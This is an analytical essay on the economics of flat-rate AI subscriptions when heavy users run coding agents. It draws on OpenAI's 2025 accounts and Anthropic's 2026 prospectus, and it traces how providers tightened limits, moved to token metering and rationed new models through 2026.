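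An agent can keep working while its user is away. If a 50-step coding job on Opus takes ten minutes and costs $3.20 at API prices, one agent running around the clock would complete 144 jobs and use $461 worth of tokens a day. In June, SemiAnalysis found an $8,000 ceiling on Claude's $200 plan. One agent would reach that ceiling in about 17 days, and five running at once would reach it in three and a half. Without the ceiling, the five agents would cost the provider more than $17,000 a month, assuming a 75% margin on API prices.

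The subscriber also has little reason to hold back. A job that costs $3.20 at API prices costs the provider perhaps 80 cents, but a subscriber with allowance to spare gains from running it even if the result is worth only ten cents. The broadband subscribers who used up expiring data had to find something to watch or download, but an AI subscriber whose weekly allowance resets in the morning can leave an agent searching for bugs overnight and ignore most of what it finds.

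Human time still limits use to some extent, because somebody has to think of work for the agents and check the results. A developer who has to review every change will quickly fall behind several agents. But this limits useful work more than it limits token use. An agent can also retry a failed task many times or start other agents, using more tokens without needing the user's attention.

Sundararajan's assumption that extra use costs the seller nothing never held for AI, even for chat. Fishburn and colleagues similarly warned in the 1990s that flat-rate plans for internet access might not be viable because serving each customer had a substantial cost. The assumption was close enough to the truth for chatbots because a short answer costs about a cent and people tire of asking. With agents, the cost of the extra use in the formula can grow from a few dollars to thousands, which is more than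 any premium customers would plausibly pay to avoid a meter.

Unlimited use still has a finite value to the customer, but this no longer protects the seller. A subscriber may get $500 of value from agents and stop caring about further work, while the agents go on using tokens. Adverse selection is also stronger, because people who plan to run agents all day know this before subscribing, whereas people choosing a telephone plan could only guess how many calls they would make next month.

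Customers probably still prefer predictable bills, and agents may strengthen that preference. A telephone customer knew that another call would cost five cents, but a developer who asks an agent to repair a program can't easily tell whether it will take 20 steps or 200. Sundararajan notes that his results also hold when customers, rather than the seller, bear the burden of tracking use, so this uncertainty is a reason to keep some kind of fixed price. A provider could combine a flat fee with a firm limit and a charge beyond it, as the broadband companies did. The customer could still predict most bills, and the provider would no longer pay for unlimited work.

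### Buying customers with cheap plans

A provider can deliberately lose money on a plan. Sundararajan recommends a low flat fee for young markets where most people are only experimenting and a few enthusiasts account for most of the use. As the market matures and use becomes more even, the seller should raise the fee and move more customers to metered prices. This advice partly fits AI subscriptions, but Sundararajan assumes that serving enthusiasts costs the seller nothing, while an AI company has to pay for their use and treat it as a marketing expense.

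Flat pricing benefits providers largely by making use a habit. Fishburn and colleagues argued that software companies want people to use a product as much as possible, so that they get used to its commands and find it hard to switch. Metered pricing discourages this use. They added that subscriptions make it easier to learn what customers need and adapt the product to them. A low price can therefore bring a provider both loyal users and information about them, even if it sells no advertising.

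The investment pays off only if subscribers stay long enough. Suppose a provider loses $50 a month on a subscriber for a year, then changes the plan and earns $20 a month from them. It has $600 to recover. If 5% of such subscribers leave each month, they stay for another 20 months on average and bring in $400 each, which isn't enough. If only 2% leave each month, they stay for another 50 months on average and bring in $1,000 each.

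Research on gyms gives providers only limited reason for hope. DellaVigna and Malmendier found that an average of 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the membership. Members who paid monthly, and could cancel at any time, were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who signed up for a year at a time. But these members used the gym too little, and the club profited from their inattention. An AI company's expensive subscribers use the product constantly and will notice a smaller allowance at once.

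They can also change providers easily. A coding agent works on files that the customer keeps, so a rival's agent can take over the same project the next day. Some developers, like Willison, already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. A chatbot that has stored years of someone's conversations may be harder to leave, but that helps a provider keep people who chat a lot, who are not the costly users.

Competition can also stop a provider from raising its price enough to recover the money. Fishburn and colleagues modeled two companies that sold nearly the same service, one for a flat fee and the other by use, and assumed that extra use cost nothing to serve. In most cases, the companies kept undercutting each other until prices approached zero. In one of the few stable cases, the flat-fee company charged $1.50 a month, but would have charged $20 without a competitor. *Competitive pricing of information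 goods* (Fishburn and Odlyzko, 1999) found that price wars remained common even when customers would pay extra for a subscription.

AI prices are unlikely to fall that far, because every answer costs the provider money and a company gains little by winning customers it serves at a loss. Rivals therefore have a reason to compete hardest for light users and leave the heaviest ones to whichever provider still has the most generous plan. A provider that cuts its allowances to recover its investment would probably lose its heaviest users first, but it would also stop losing money on them.

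## Do AI companies lose money because of heavy users?

Outsiders can't see how much of their allowance subscribers use, but they can work out an upper limit on what heavy users cost a company. The company can't spend more on heavy subscribers than it spends on serving all its paying customers. If that total is small compared with the company's loss, something else must explain most of the loss.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

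The technology writer Ed Zitron published these figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. They come from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
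| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of supplying what it sells, is mostly computing. Subtracting it from 2025 revenue leaves $5.57 billion, a gross margin of 43%, up from 28% the year before. OpenAI also spent $19.18 billion on research and development, more than its revenue. Microsoft alone charged it $10.59 billion for research, which Zitron thinks was most likely for training models, and $6.05 billion toward the cost of revenue. Revenue beat OpenAI's own target, as Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, so weak sales don't explain the loss.

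Zitron also reported that OpenAI had a net loss of $38.5 billion, nearly twice its operating loss. Most of the difference comes from investors' rights to convert their stakes into shares. These rights became more valuable during 2025, and OpenAI recorded a loss of $41.55 billion on them and on its warrants, without paying out that money. It then assigned $21.8 billion of the resulting total loss to other owners. Neither entry reflects the cost of answering questions, so the operating loss is the figure to explain.

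### A ceiling on the cost of heavy users

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho's study for Epoch AI, *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), cites a report by The Information that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025. Even if heavy subscribers had used all of that computing and paid nothing, OpenAI would still have had an operating loss of $16.4 billion without them. Their actual effect on the loss must have been smaller, because the $4.5 billion also covered light users and heavy users pay fees.

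The best-known evidence that heavy users lose OpenAI money is a January 2025 post on X by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that the company was losing money on its $200 Pro plan, launched a month earlier, because people used it much more than expected. But a loss on one plan can be small for the whole company. Even if OpenAI had lost $174 a month on each of a million Pro subscribers throughout 2025, that would have made up only a tenth of its operating loss that year.

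Altman was also describing the plan's first weeks, long before OpenAI halved the allowance for new subscribers. The company's gross margin rose in the year after the remark, but cheaper models or growing API sales could have raised it even if Pro kept losing money.

The PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes (2026), in *An Eye on OpenAI*, estimated that OpenAI lost $40 to $50 a month on each paying user in the first quarter of 2026. He divided all the company's costs, including research, among 55 million subscribers, so the estimate doesn't show that subscriptions themselves lose money. Rolfes also estimated that OpenAI spent $3.8 billion that quarter on computing to serve customers. That is about $23 a month per subscriber, compared with about $35 in revenue.

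Rolfes also lists the $200 plan among those that cover their cost, but this is based on comparing the plan's price with the cost of serving an average subscriber. People who pay $200 presumably use far more than average.

Heavy users could have caused a larger part of the loss in 2026 than in 2025. The $3.8 billion is 55% of the $6.9 billion that Rolfes estimates OpenAI lost in the first quarter, although the $3.8 billion appears to include free users. Coding agents have spread further since then. Rolfes's breakdown of the quarter can't show how much of the loss heavy users caused, because it assumes that research cost only 20% of revenue, when the audited figure for 2025 was 147%. It also puts $6.7 billion of costs under "infrastructure/other."

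### What free users cost

Rolfes estimates that OpenAI spends about $2.9 billion a year serving 910 million free users, but doesn't show the calculation. That spending comes to about 27 cents per user per month, which would pay for 20 short questions at Sonnet's API prices, so the estimate is plausible for people who use a chatbot now and then. The number of free users is less certain. In the same note, Rolfes puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 905 million, including those who pay, so the 910 million must include people who don't use it every week.

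Sevilla and colleagues arrive at a higher figure. The Information reported that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, and subtracting the $4.5 billion for paying users leaves about $4 billion for everyone else. On either estimate, free users probably cost OpenAI more than heavy subscribers did. To cost OpenAI even the lower estimate of $2.9 billion, heavy subscribers would have had to use nearly two-thirds of the computing that served paying users, and even more once their fees are counted.

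Costs vary widely around this average, depending on the product. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that people made about 330 million short videos with Sora 2, OpenAI's video app, at a cost of roughly $250 million. One video therefore cost about as much as serving an average free user for nearly three months.

It isn't clear where OpenAI records the cost of free users. Rolfes includes it in the direct costs that determine gross margin. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI counts it as sales and marketing, because a free chatbot is the company's main way of advertising its paid plans. They noticed that The Information first put sales and marketing for 2024 at $300 million, but later implied it was over $1 billion. Adding the cost of free users would explain the jump, and the later figure fits the $1.11 billion in the audited accounts.

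The 2025 accounts support part of this explanation. If OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference, its $7.5 billion cost of revenue can't include all of it, so at least $500 million must be recorded elsewhere. But Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's computing, accounted for only $527 million of sales and marketing expenses. If the full $4 billion is in that category, other suppliers must have provided most of the computing for free users.

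Paying customers as a group covered their direct costs in either case. If OpenAI spent the whole $7.5 billion on them, its margin on them was 43%. If serving them cost only the $4.5 billion, the margin was 66%, before Microsoft's share of revenue and other direct costs. Both figures combine API sales with subscriptions, so neither is the API margin used in the break-even formula.

### Does a model earn back its research costs?

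Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have suggested that each model earns enough to cover its own development, and that their companies lose money because they are already paying for the next one. Suppose a company spent $1 billion developing a model last year, and the model earns $2 billion this year after running costs. If the company also spends $5 billion this year on a successor, it reports a loss of $3 billion, even though the first model earned twice its development cost.

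Sevilla and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. They estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products in those four months and spent about $4 billion on inference for both paying and free users. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of the remaining gross profit of about $2 billion. In the four months before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development.

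At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the $5 billion spent on research. OpenAI replaced it after four months, and Sevilla and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Free users don't account for the whole shortfall. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that they made up 40% to 50% of inference, so without them the gross profit would have been $3.6 billion to $4 billion, still less than the cost of the research.

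These figures depend on which research counts toward GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues included only four months of it, and they assumed that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research that year, when the audited total was $19.18 billion. Both choices make GPT-5 look better. But some of the research they included will also improve later models, so counting all of it toward GPT-5 makes GPT-5 look worse than it was.

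The next table removes one cost at a time from OpenAI's 2025 accounts and leaves revenue unchanged. The first two rows use estimates of inference spending, while the third uses only audited figures.

| Cost removed | Operating result |
|---|---|
| All inference for paying users | $16.4 billion loss |
| Inference for free users | $16.9 to $18.0 billion loss |
| Research and development | $1.7 billion loss |
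| Research and free users | $1.2 to $2.3 billion profit |

With the same heavy users but no research and no free tier, OpenAI would have made a profit. This makes research by far the largest of the three causes, at least for 2025. But OpenAI couldn't have gone without research for long. If a rival can overtake a leading model within three months, a company that stops research will soon lose its subscribers. Some research spending is therefore a cost of keeping customers, including heavy users, and there is no obvious way to divide it among them.

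### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, describes a company much closer to breaking even. Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from revaluing investors' notes, much as OpenAI's did. Its positive cash flow for the half year came partly from the timing of customers' payments and its own payments to suppliers.

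An amended filing later added third-quarter results. The table combines figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor research firm Sacra. The first two computing figures are calculated from ratios and totals in Sacra's profile.

| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
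| Computing and infrastructure | about 3.4 | about 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating result | about −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic blamed its return to a loss on computing costs and donation charges, not on subscribers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts, and recorded $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and contract discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, slightly more than the whole operating loss.

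Heavy users can't have had much effect on most of Anthropic's revenue. Sacra reports that customers who paid by the amount they used brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, while subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21%.

Whether subscriptions covered their own costs depends on how much computing subscribers used. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing in the nine months, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. If all the computing went to inference, SemiAnalysis's 40% share for subscribers would come to $7.5 billion, which is $0.6 billion more than subscriptions brought in. But the $18.8 billion also includes research. If research took a tenth of it, 40% of the rest would come to less than subscription revenue. If subscribers used 60% of the inference computing, research would have had to take at least 39% of the total for subscriptions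 to cover their costs.

Subscriptions bring in 21% of revenue according to the prospectus, not the 10% assumed in the earlier estimate of how much subscribers use. Since subscribers use 40% of the inference computing, they pay about 40% as much per unit of computing as other customers do, rather than one sixth as much. At that rate, a $200 fee buys about $500 of use at API prices, or 6% of the June ceiling. That is below the 10% break-even point, so the plan would make money on average. Personal plans could still do worse, because the 21% presumably includes business seats.

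Anthropic's margin remains uncertain. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of revenue at $2.4 billion for the first half, which implies a gross margin of 85%. But it also puts research computing at $9.7 billion, and the two figures add up to far more than the $8.95 billion that Franzen reports for all computing and infrastructure. Before the prospectus became public, PitchBook (2026) had estimated a second-quarter margin of about 44%. If all computing were counted as a cost of serving customers, the half-year margin would be 45%, but Sacra warns that the computing total includes other work. Under June's limits, the $200 Claude plan would break even when a subscriber used 17% of the allowance if the margin were 85%, or 4.5% if it were 45%.

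The evidence on ordinary office use is better. People who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average through Claude's Enterprise plan, according to Rijo. If that is the value of their use at API prices, and the margin is 75%, they cost Anthropic less than $19 a month each on average. A $20 plan would roughly cover the cost of that much use. Heavy users in the sense used here are therefore probably mostly developers and other people who run agents for hours.

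These subscribers may have added to the third-quarter loss indirectly. Just over half of Anthropic's computing spending that quarter went on the short-term capacity. When a company has to rent extra machines, it pays the higher price for every additional job, including those subscribers run within their allowance. If subscribers had run fewer agents overnight, Anthropic might have been able to rent fewer machines. It is impossible to tell how many fewer, because customers on metered billing and Anthropic's own research also needed computing.

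Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases put it under far more financial pressure than its subscriptions could. According to Sacra, they require it to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, about ten times what subscriptions brought in during the previous nine months. Even a large improvement in subscription profits would cover only a small part of that amount.

### What company totals can't show

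Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish its margin by type of subscriber. Rolfes expected OpenAI's eventual prospectus to omit revenue by segment, the number of subscribers on each plan and the cost of inference per token. Without these figures, the same company totals are consistent with very different losses on heavy users. The table shows two imaginary companies, each with $13 billion in revenue from paying customers and $4.5 billion in costs to serve them.

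| Customers | Revenue at each company | Cost at company A | Cost at company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light subscribers | $8 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Heavy subscribers | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| API customers | $4 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

Company A loses $100 million a year on its heavy subscribers and company B loses $2 billion, but investors could not tell them apart from their totals alone. Tighter limits could raise company B's profit by up to $2 billion a year without reducing its research or the number of free users it serves, while company A would gain far less. How strictly a provider limits use is therefore some indirect evidence of what its heavy users cost.

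## What have providers done about heavy users?

A company that loses a lot of money on heavy users has a strong reason to limit their use or charge them more. Since the summer of 2025, companies that sell coding agents have tightened limits, started charging by the token and left expensive tools and models out of their plans. Customers objected to many of these changes, and the companies withdrew some of them. The table shows the status of the main changes as of early December 2026.

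| Date | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Cursor charges by computing used, not by request | Customers canceled and the chief executive apologized |
| August 2025 | Anthropic adds weekly limits | Still in force |
| April 2026 | Anthropic bars outside agents from flat-rate use | Took effect April 4 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI measures Codex use in tokens | Took effect April 2 and 23 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic drops Claude Code from Pro for some new customers | Withdrawn within 24 hours |
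| June 2026 | GitHub Copilot moves to credits | Took effect June 1 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic plans separate credits for automated use | Unclear |
| June 2026 | Anthropic plans to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions | $200 plan included Fable models by October |
| August 2026 | OpenAI restores a five-hour limit on Plus | Took effect August 25 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI halves the $200 plan's allowance | Applied to new subscribers for a month, then canceled |
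| November 2026 | OpenAI combines chat and agent allowances | Tested on some Pro subscribers, with wider rollout due in December |

### Limits

In July 2025, Anthropic announced that it would add weekly limits to its paid personal plans on August 28, alongside the existing five-hour limits. It estimated that the weekly limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers. The announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), described customers who ran the coding agent Claude Code around the clock and one who "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan."

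Suppose that customer used $20,000 worth of tokens in a month, at API prices. With a 75% margin, Anthropic would have spent $5,000 on someone who paid $200. Covering that loss would take the surplus from 40 of the light users in the earlier 100-subscriber example. A weekly cap limits such losses without affecting most other customers. Some of the heaviest accounts may have had several users, since Anthropic told VentureBeat that it had found customers sharing accounts and reselling access.

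The limits were generous for Sonnet 4 and fairly tight for the larger Opus 4. VentureBeat reported that most $200 subscribers could expect 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 hours of Opus 4 a week. A week has only 168 hours, so a subscriber would have to run more than one agent at a time to reach the Sonnet limit, but a developer who used Opus throughout an ordinary working week could reach the Opus limit with a single agent.

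Subscribers who reach a limit can usually pay to continue. Anthropic offered extra use at API prices when it announced the weekly caps. OpenAI sells credits for Codex and for ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks such as building presentations. These sales can make a heavy user profitable, but only if the person buys a lot. At a 75% margin, someone who used the full $8,000 allowance of Claude's $200 plan in June cost Anthropic $1,800 more than the fee. That subscriber would have needed to buy $2,400 of extra use to cover the difference.

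Some limits mainly affect when people use the service. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI abruptly restores harsh 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus* reports that OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit for its $20 plan on July 13, 2026, and brought it back six weeks later. Subscribers who reach the limit can wait or buy credits, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*.

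Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex and ChatGPT, said the limit would "smoothen the load on our compute" and let OpenAI keep the weekly allowance generous. The technology site tbreak also quotes him as saying that casual users were accidentally using up a whole week's allowance and getting confused. The first reason fits the earlier point about full machines, since a job costs OpenAI less if the subscriber puts it off until a quieter hour.

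In November, OpenAI began testing a single allowance for ordinary chats and Work tasks, which previously had separate limits. *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the allowance will also cover Codex and that OpenAI will measure it in tokens instead of messages. Chats with the fast Instant model won't count toward it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how large the allowance will be.

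An OpenAI spokesperson said the change might cause a small number of heavy users to reach their limits sooner, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*. OpenAI planned to extend the system to Plus, Pro and Business plans in December. Around the start of that month, TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* described Plus users complaining about how fast they used up their new limits, which suggests that the rollout had reached some of them.

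Companies can also tighten a limit by changing how they count usage. *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026) describes an email in which OpenAI told customers that it had counted some requests to its newest models as less usage than it should have. After the correction, subscribers reached their limits sooner for the same price. OpenAI gave no figures, so subscribers couldn't tell how much use they had lost.

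### Metering

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, was one of the first to change how it charged. In mid-2025 it switched from counting requests to measuring the computing each request used, so one long request could use as much of a customer's allowance as many short ones. Many customers canceled, and the chief executive apologized publicly, according to the Chinese technology writer 张勇毅 (2026) in *为什么AI服务订阅制，注定会走向消亡？*.

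OpenAI made a similar change to Codex on April 2, 2026, for personal plans, Business plans and new Enterprise customers, and extended it to existing Enterprise customers three weeks later. It switched from counting messages to counting tokens, at rates that Willison found to match its API prices. Personal subscribers still got a steeply discounted allowance with their monthly fee. Willison's roughly $1,000 of Codex use on a $100 plan came after the change.

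Anthropic's large business customers lost most of that discount. In August 2025, Enterprise seats included what Anthropic described as enough use for a typical workday. Anthropic later switched to charging $20 a month per seat plus API prices for all use. A spokesperson dated the change to November 2025, but Willison notes that existing customers were learning of it only as they renewed their contracts. Companies that pay API prices also pay more when they switch to a more expensive model, such as GPT-5.5, which was released in April and cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4.

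GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, made one of the most complete changes. It had sold its coding assistant, Copilot, with a monthly allowance of "premium requests." In its announcement, GitHub (2026) explained that a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost the customer the same amount. It said that it had absorbed much of the rising cost of inference, but that "the current premium request model is no longer sustainable."

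On June 1, GitHub replaced the requests with credits, which customers spend at each model's API prices. The monthly fees stayed the same:

| Copilot plan | Monthly fee | Included credits |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 |
| Business, per seat | $19 | $19 ($30 from June to August) |
| Enterprise, per seat | $39 | $39 ($70 from June to August) |

At the API prices used earlier, the $10 in credits would buy about 740 short questions to Sonnet or three of the 50-step coding jobs on Opus. GitHub still included unlimited code completions, the short suggestions that appear as a developer types. But it stopped letting people who had used up their allowance continue on a cheaper model. They now had to buy more credits or wait for the next month's.

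GitHub softened the change for some customers. Existing business customers got extra credits for three months, so their included use fell by more than a third when the promotion ended. They could also pool credits across the organization, which lets heavy users draw on credits that light users don't need. People who had paid for a year kept the old system until their plan expired, but GitHub counted each use of a model as more requests than before.

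Under the new terms, GitHub cannot lose money on included use as long as it pays no more than the API price for tokens. In the break-even formula, P and V are both $10, so a customer who uses the full allowance costs GitHub no more than the fee. By comparison, SemiAnalysis found in June that full use of a $200 plan was worth 40 times its price at Anthropic and 70 times at OpenAI.

GitHub and Cursor also had more reason than the labs to meter their customers. Willison cites a 2025 report that the two accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in revenue at the time. Anthropic pays only what its tokens cost to produce, but a company that resells them may have to pay the full API price. Large buyers can negotiate discounts, but the price still has to cover the supplier's costs and probably some profit. A level of use that is barely profitable for Anthropic can therefore cause large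 losses for a reseller.

GitHub also wrote that metering reduced "the need to gate heavy users," and promised to loosen usage limits after the change. A customer who pays for every token is worth more to the company when they use more, so the company no longer has to discourage heavy use. It may even have a reason to let agents use more tokens than a job needs.

Metered customers have a reason to cut back. Uber's technology chief said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly because of Claude Code. Microsoft began canceling Claude Code licenses, partly for financial reasons, according to one reporter's sources. Willison argues that neither story shows the tools have failed, because customers often complain about the price of something they value. The drop in Copilot use after June would be better evidence of how much heavy use the old pricing had encouraged,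 but GitHub doesn't appear to have published it.

### Leaving things out of the plan

On April 4, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run outside agents on flat-rate plans. Cherny blamed limited capacity. Subscribers could still connect tools such as OpenClaw to Claude, but they had to pay for that use separately.

Anthropic tested a much broader restriction on April 21, when its pricing page showed that the $20 Pro plan no longer included Claude Code. After an outcry, the company reversed the change within 24 hours and described it as a small test on about 2% of new signups, 张勇毅 reports.

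In May, Anthropic announced a narrower plan. From June 15, subscribers would use separate credits, charged at API prices, when they ran Claude from their own programs or left it running unattended. The flat rate would still cover a developer typing instructions into Claude Code, but the same developer's overnight script would use the credits. It isn't clear whether Anthropic went ahead with it.

Anthropic also tried to restrict access to a new model, Claude Fable 5. It released the model on June 9 and included it in paid plans only until June 22. After that, subscribers would have to buy credits at API prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as for Opus 4.8. During those two weeks, Fable also used up a subscriber's allowance about twice as fast as Opus did. One developer on the $100 plan used nearly $100 worth of tokens in a single session.

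SemiAnalysis had predicted that AI companies would withhold new models from subscriptions sooner than cut usage limits. Anthropic's June announcement seemed to confirm this, but later events mostly didn't. By October, its $200 plan let subscribers spend up to half their allowance on Fable 5.1. *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026) reports that the plan had a separate weekly limit for Fable in November, so Anthropic was still rationing the model rather than removing it.

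OpenAI made its new GPT-6 Astra available in Codex and Work even to subscribers on the $20 plan, according to *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. It reserved GPT-6 Pro, which is based on Astra, for more expensive personal plans and for organizations. Over the same period, it restored the five-hour limit on Plus and cut the allowance for new subscribers to the $200 plan. OpenAI was therefore more willing to tighten limits than to withhold the model, whereas SemiAnalysis had predicted the opposite.

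The two methods are also less distinct than the prediction assumes. A provider can include a model but make it use up the allowance so fast that subscribers can run it only occasionally, which has much the same effect for them as a tighter limit. On the $500 ChatGPT plan, for example, the fastest setting for Astra uses the allowance at eight times the standard rate. Someone whose allowance covers 40 hours of work at the standard rate could finish only an eighth of that work at the fastest setting.

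### Customers push back

Providers have sometimes raised limits within days of customer complaints. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, people on the $20 plan complained that they could send it only 80 messages every three hours. The company doubled the limit for a weekend, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT changes following user feedback*. Many developers also objected when Anthropic announced weekly limits that summer, but Anthropic kept the limits.

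In October 2026, OpenAI made its largest reversal, on its decision to halve the allowance of its $200 plan. The cut had applied to new subscribers since September 29, while existing ones could keep the old allowance until October 29, according to the October version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Customers evidently didn't accept that more efficient models made up for the cut.

OpenAI canceled the cut on October 30, the day it would have reached existing subscribers. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, attributes the decision to customers' complaints. The November version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* confirms that new $200 subscribers got the old allowance back. OpenAI also doubled the allowances of the $100 and $500 plans, which had not been facing a cut.

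The reversal weakens the earlier estimate that the $200 plan would break even when a subscriber used 28% of the allowance, all of it on Astra. With twice the allowance and the same 75% margin, the plan would break even at 14% usage. The heaviest users could again cost OpenAI far more than they paid.

At almost the same time, Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit on its own $200 plan for verified accounts. 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026) treats both changes as competition for subscribers. Weekly allowances stayed the same, according to EconoTimes, but the change could still cost Anthropic money. People who used to lose part of their weekly allowance because they couldn't work in every five-hour window can now use it all in a few long sessions.

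In June 2026, two other subscribers, Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith, brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, according to Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*. Anthropic had advertised its $100 and $200 plans as offering five and 20 times more usage than Pro. Those multiples applied to each five-hour session, but the weekly limits rose by less. By the plaintiffs' calculation for Sonnet 4, the $100 plan allowed 3.5 times as much weekly use as Pro, and the $200 plan allowed six times as much at ten times the price.

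Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports that Anthropic argued customers should have understood the multiples as applying to each session. On November 6, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let the main claims proceed. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss* that the advertising was "plausibly misleading," because people who pay monthly could expect the multiples to apply to the whole month. At this stage a judge must take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Anthropic misled anyone.

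Tse allowed claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract, along with Smith's claim under a California consumer law. But he rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods (Constantin, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, 2026). The case therefore mainly threatens providers that advertise allowances unclearly, and does less to stop them from reducing those allowances. The plaintiffs had until December 2 to amend their complaint, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026). If they didn't, Anthropic has to respond by December 16.

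Even how much more use the $200 plan allows than the $20 plan is hard to establish. SemiAnalysis's June test of Claude implied 20 times as much, but Anthropic now advertises ten times as much weekly use. The figures come from different models and dates, which may explain much of the disagreement. To check Anthropic's figure, a customer would have had to use both plans up to their limits.

### Competition over price

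Competition makes it harder for providers to recover their costs from subscribers. Google cut the price of its entry plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month. Subscribers to that plan probably use little computing, so their payments help cover heavier users. Suppose a light subscriber costs Google $2 a month to serve. The cut would reduce the surplus from that subscriber from $5.99 to $2.99, and Google would need about twice as many light subscribers to cover the same loss on a heavy one.

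OpenAI and Google have also given heavy users less expensive options. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced a $100 monthly plan with five times the Codex use of its $20 Plus plan, according to VentureBeat. Before that, subscribers who needed more than Plus had to pay $200. In May Google cut the price of its most expensive plan from $250 to $200 a month, PYMNTS reports.

Buyers have trouble comparing these offers because allowances change even when prices don't. The Decoder's *OpenAI employee tries to explain usage limits* reports Sottiaux's explanation that the $100 plan gave at least 10 times the use of Plus, and the $200 plan at least 20 times. Both figures included a temporary doubling that was due to end on May 31. The $200 plan had included it since February, but OpenAI had never clearly documented it. A subscriber could therefore lose half the allowance when a promotion ended, even if the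 provider announced no cut.

By the earlier argument about competition, companies would compete hardest for light users and leave the costly ones to their rivals. Google's entry plan fits that, but the October changes at OpenAI and Anthropic don't. One possible explanation is that heavy users cost less than the maximum allowance suggests. PYMNTS cites an estimate by the cost-management company Finout that power users of Anthropic's $200 plan use $600 to $1,500 a month at API prices. At a 75% margin on those prices, serving them would cost $150 to $375, so some would still be profitable. Another is that the companies accept losses on heavy users because those users help win business customers.

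Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, began testing AI subscriptions at $7.99 to $19.99 in May and considered charging $199.99 for its Hatch agent. PYMNTS takes this as a sign that even Meta sees limits to what advertising can fund. It also suggests that expensive AI use doesn't naturally lead to advertising, since Meta already had a huge advertising business and still started charging.

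### Where the pressure went

The companies' explanations support the idea that heavy use creates financial pressure. GitHub said the cost of agents made its old pricing unsustainable, and Anthropic described a few customers as very costly to support. Both companies tried to recover the money from heavy users or limit their use, and neither proposed advertising or selling data in its announcement. A later section covers GitHub's separate use of customer data.

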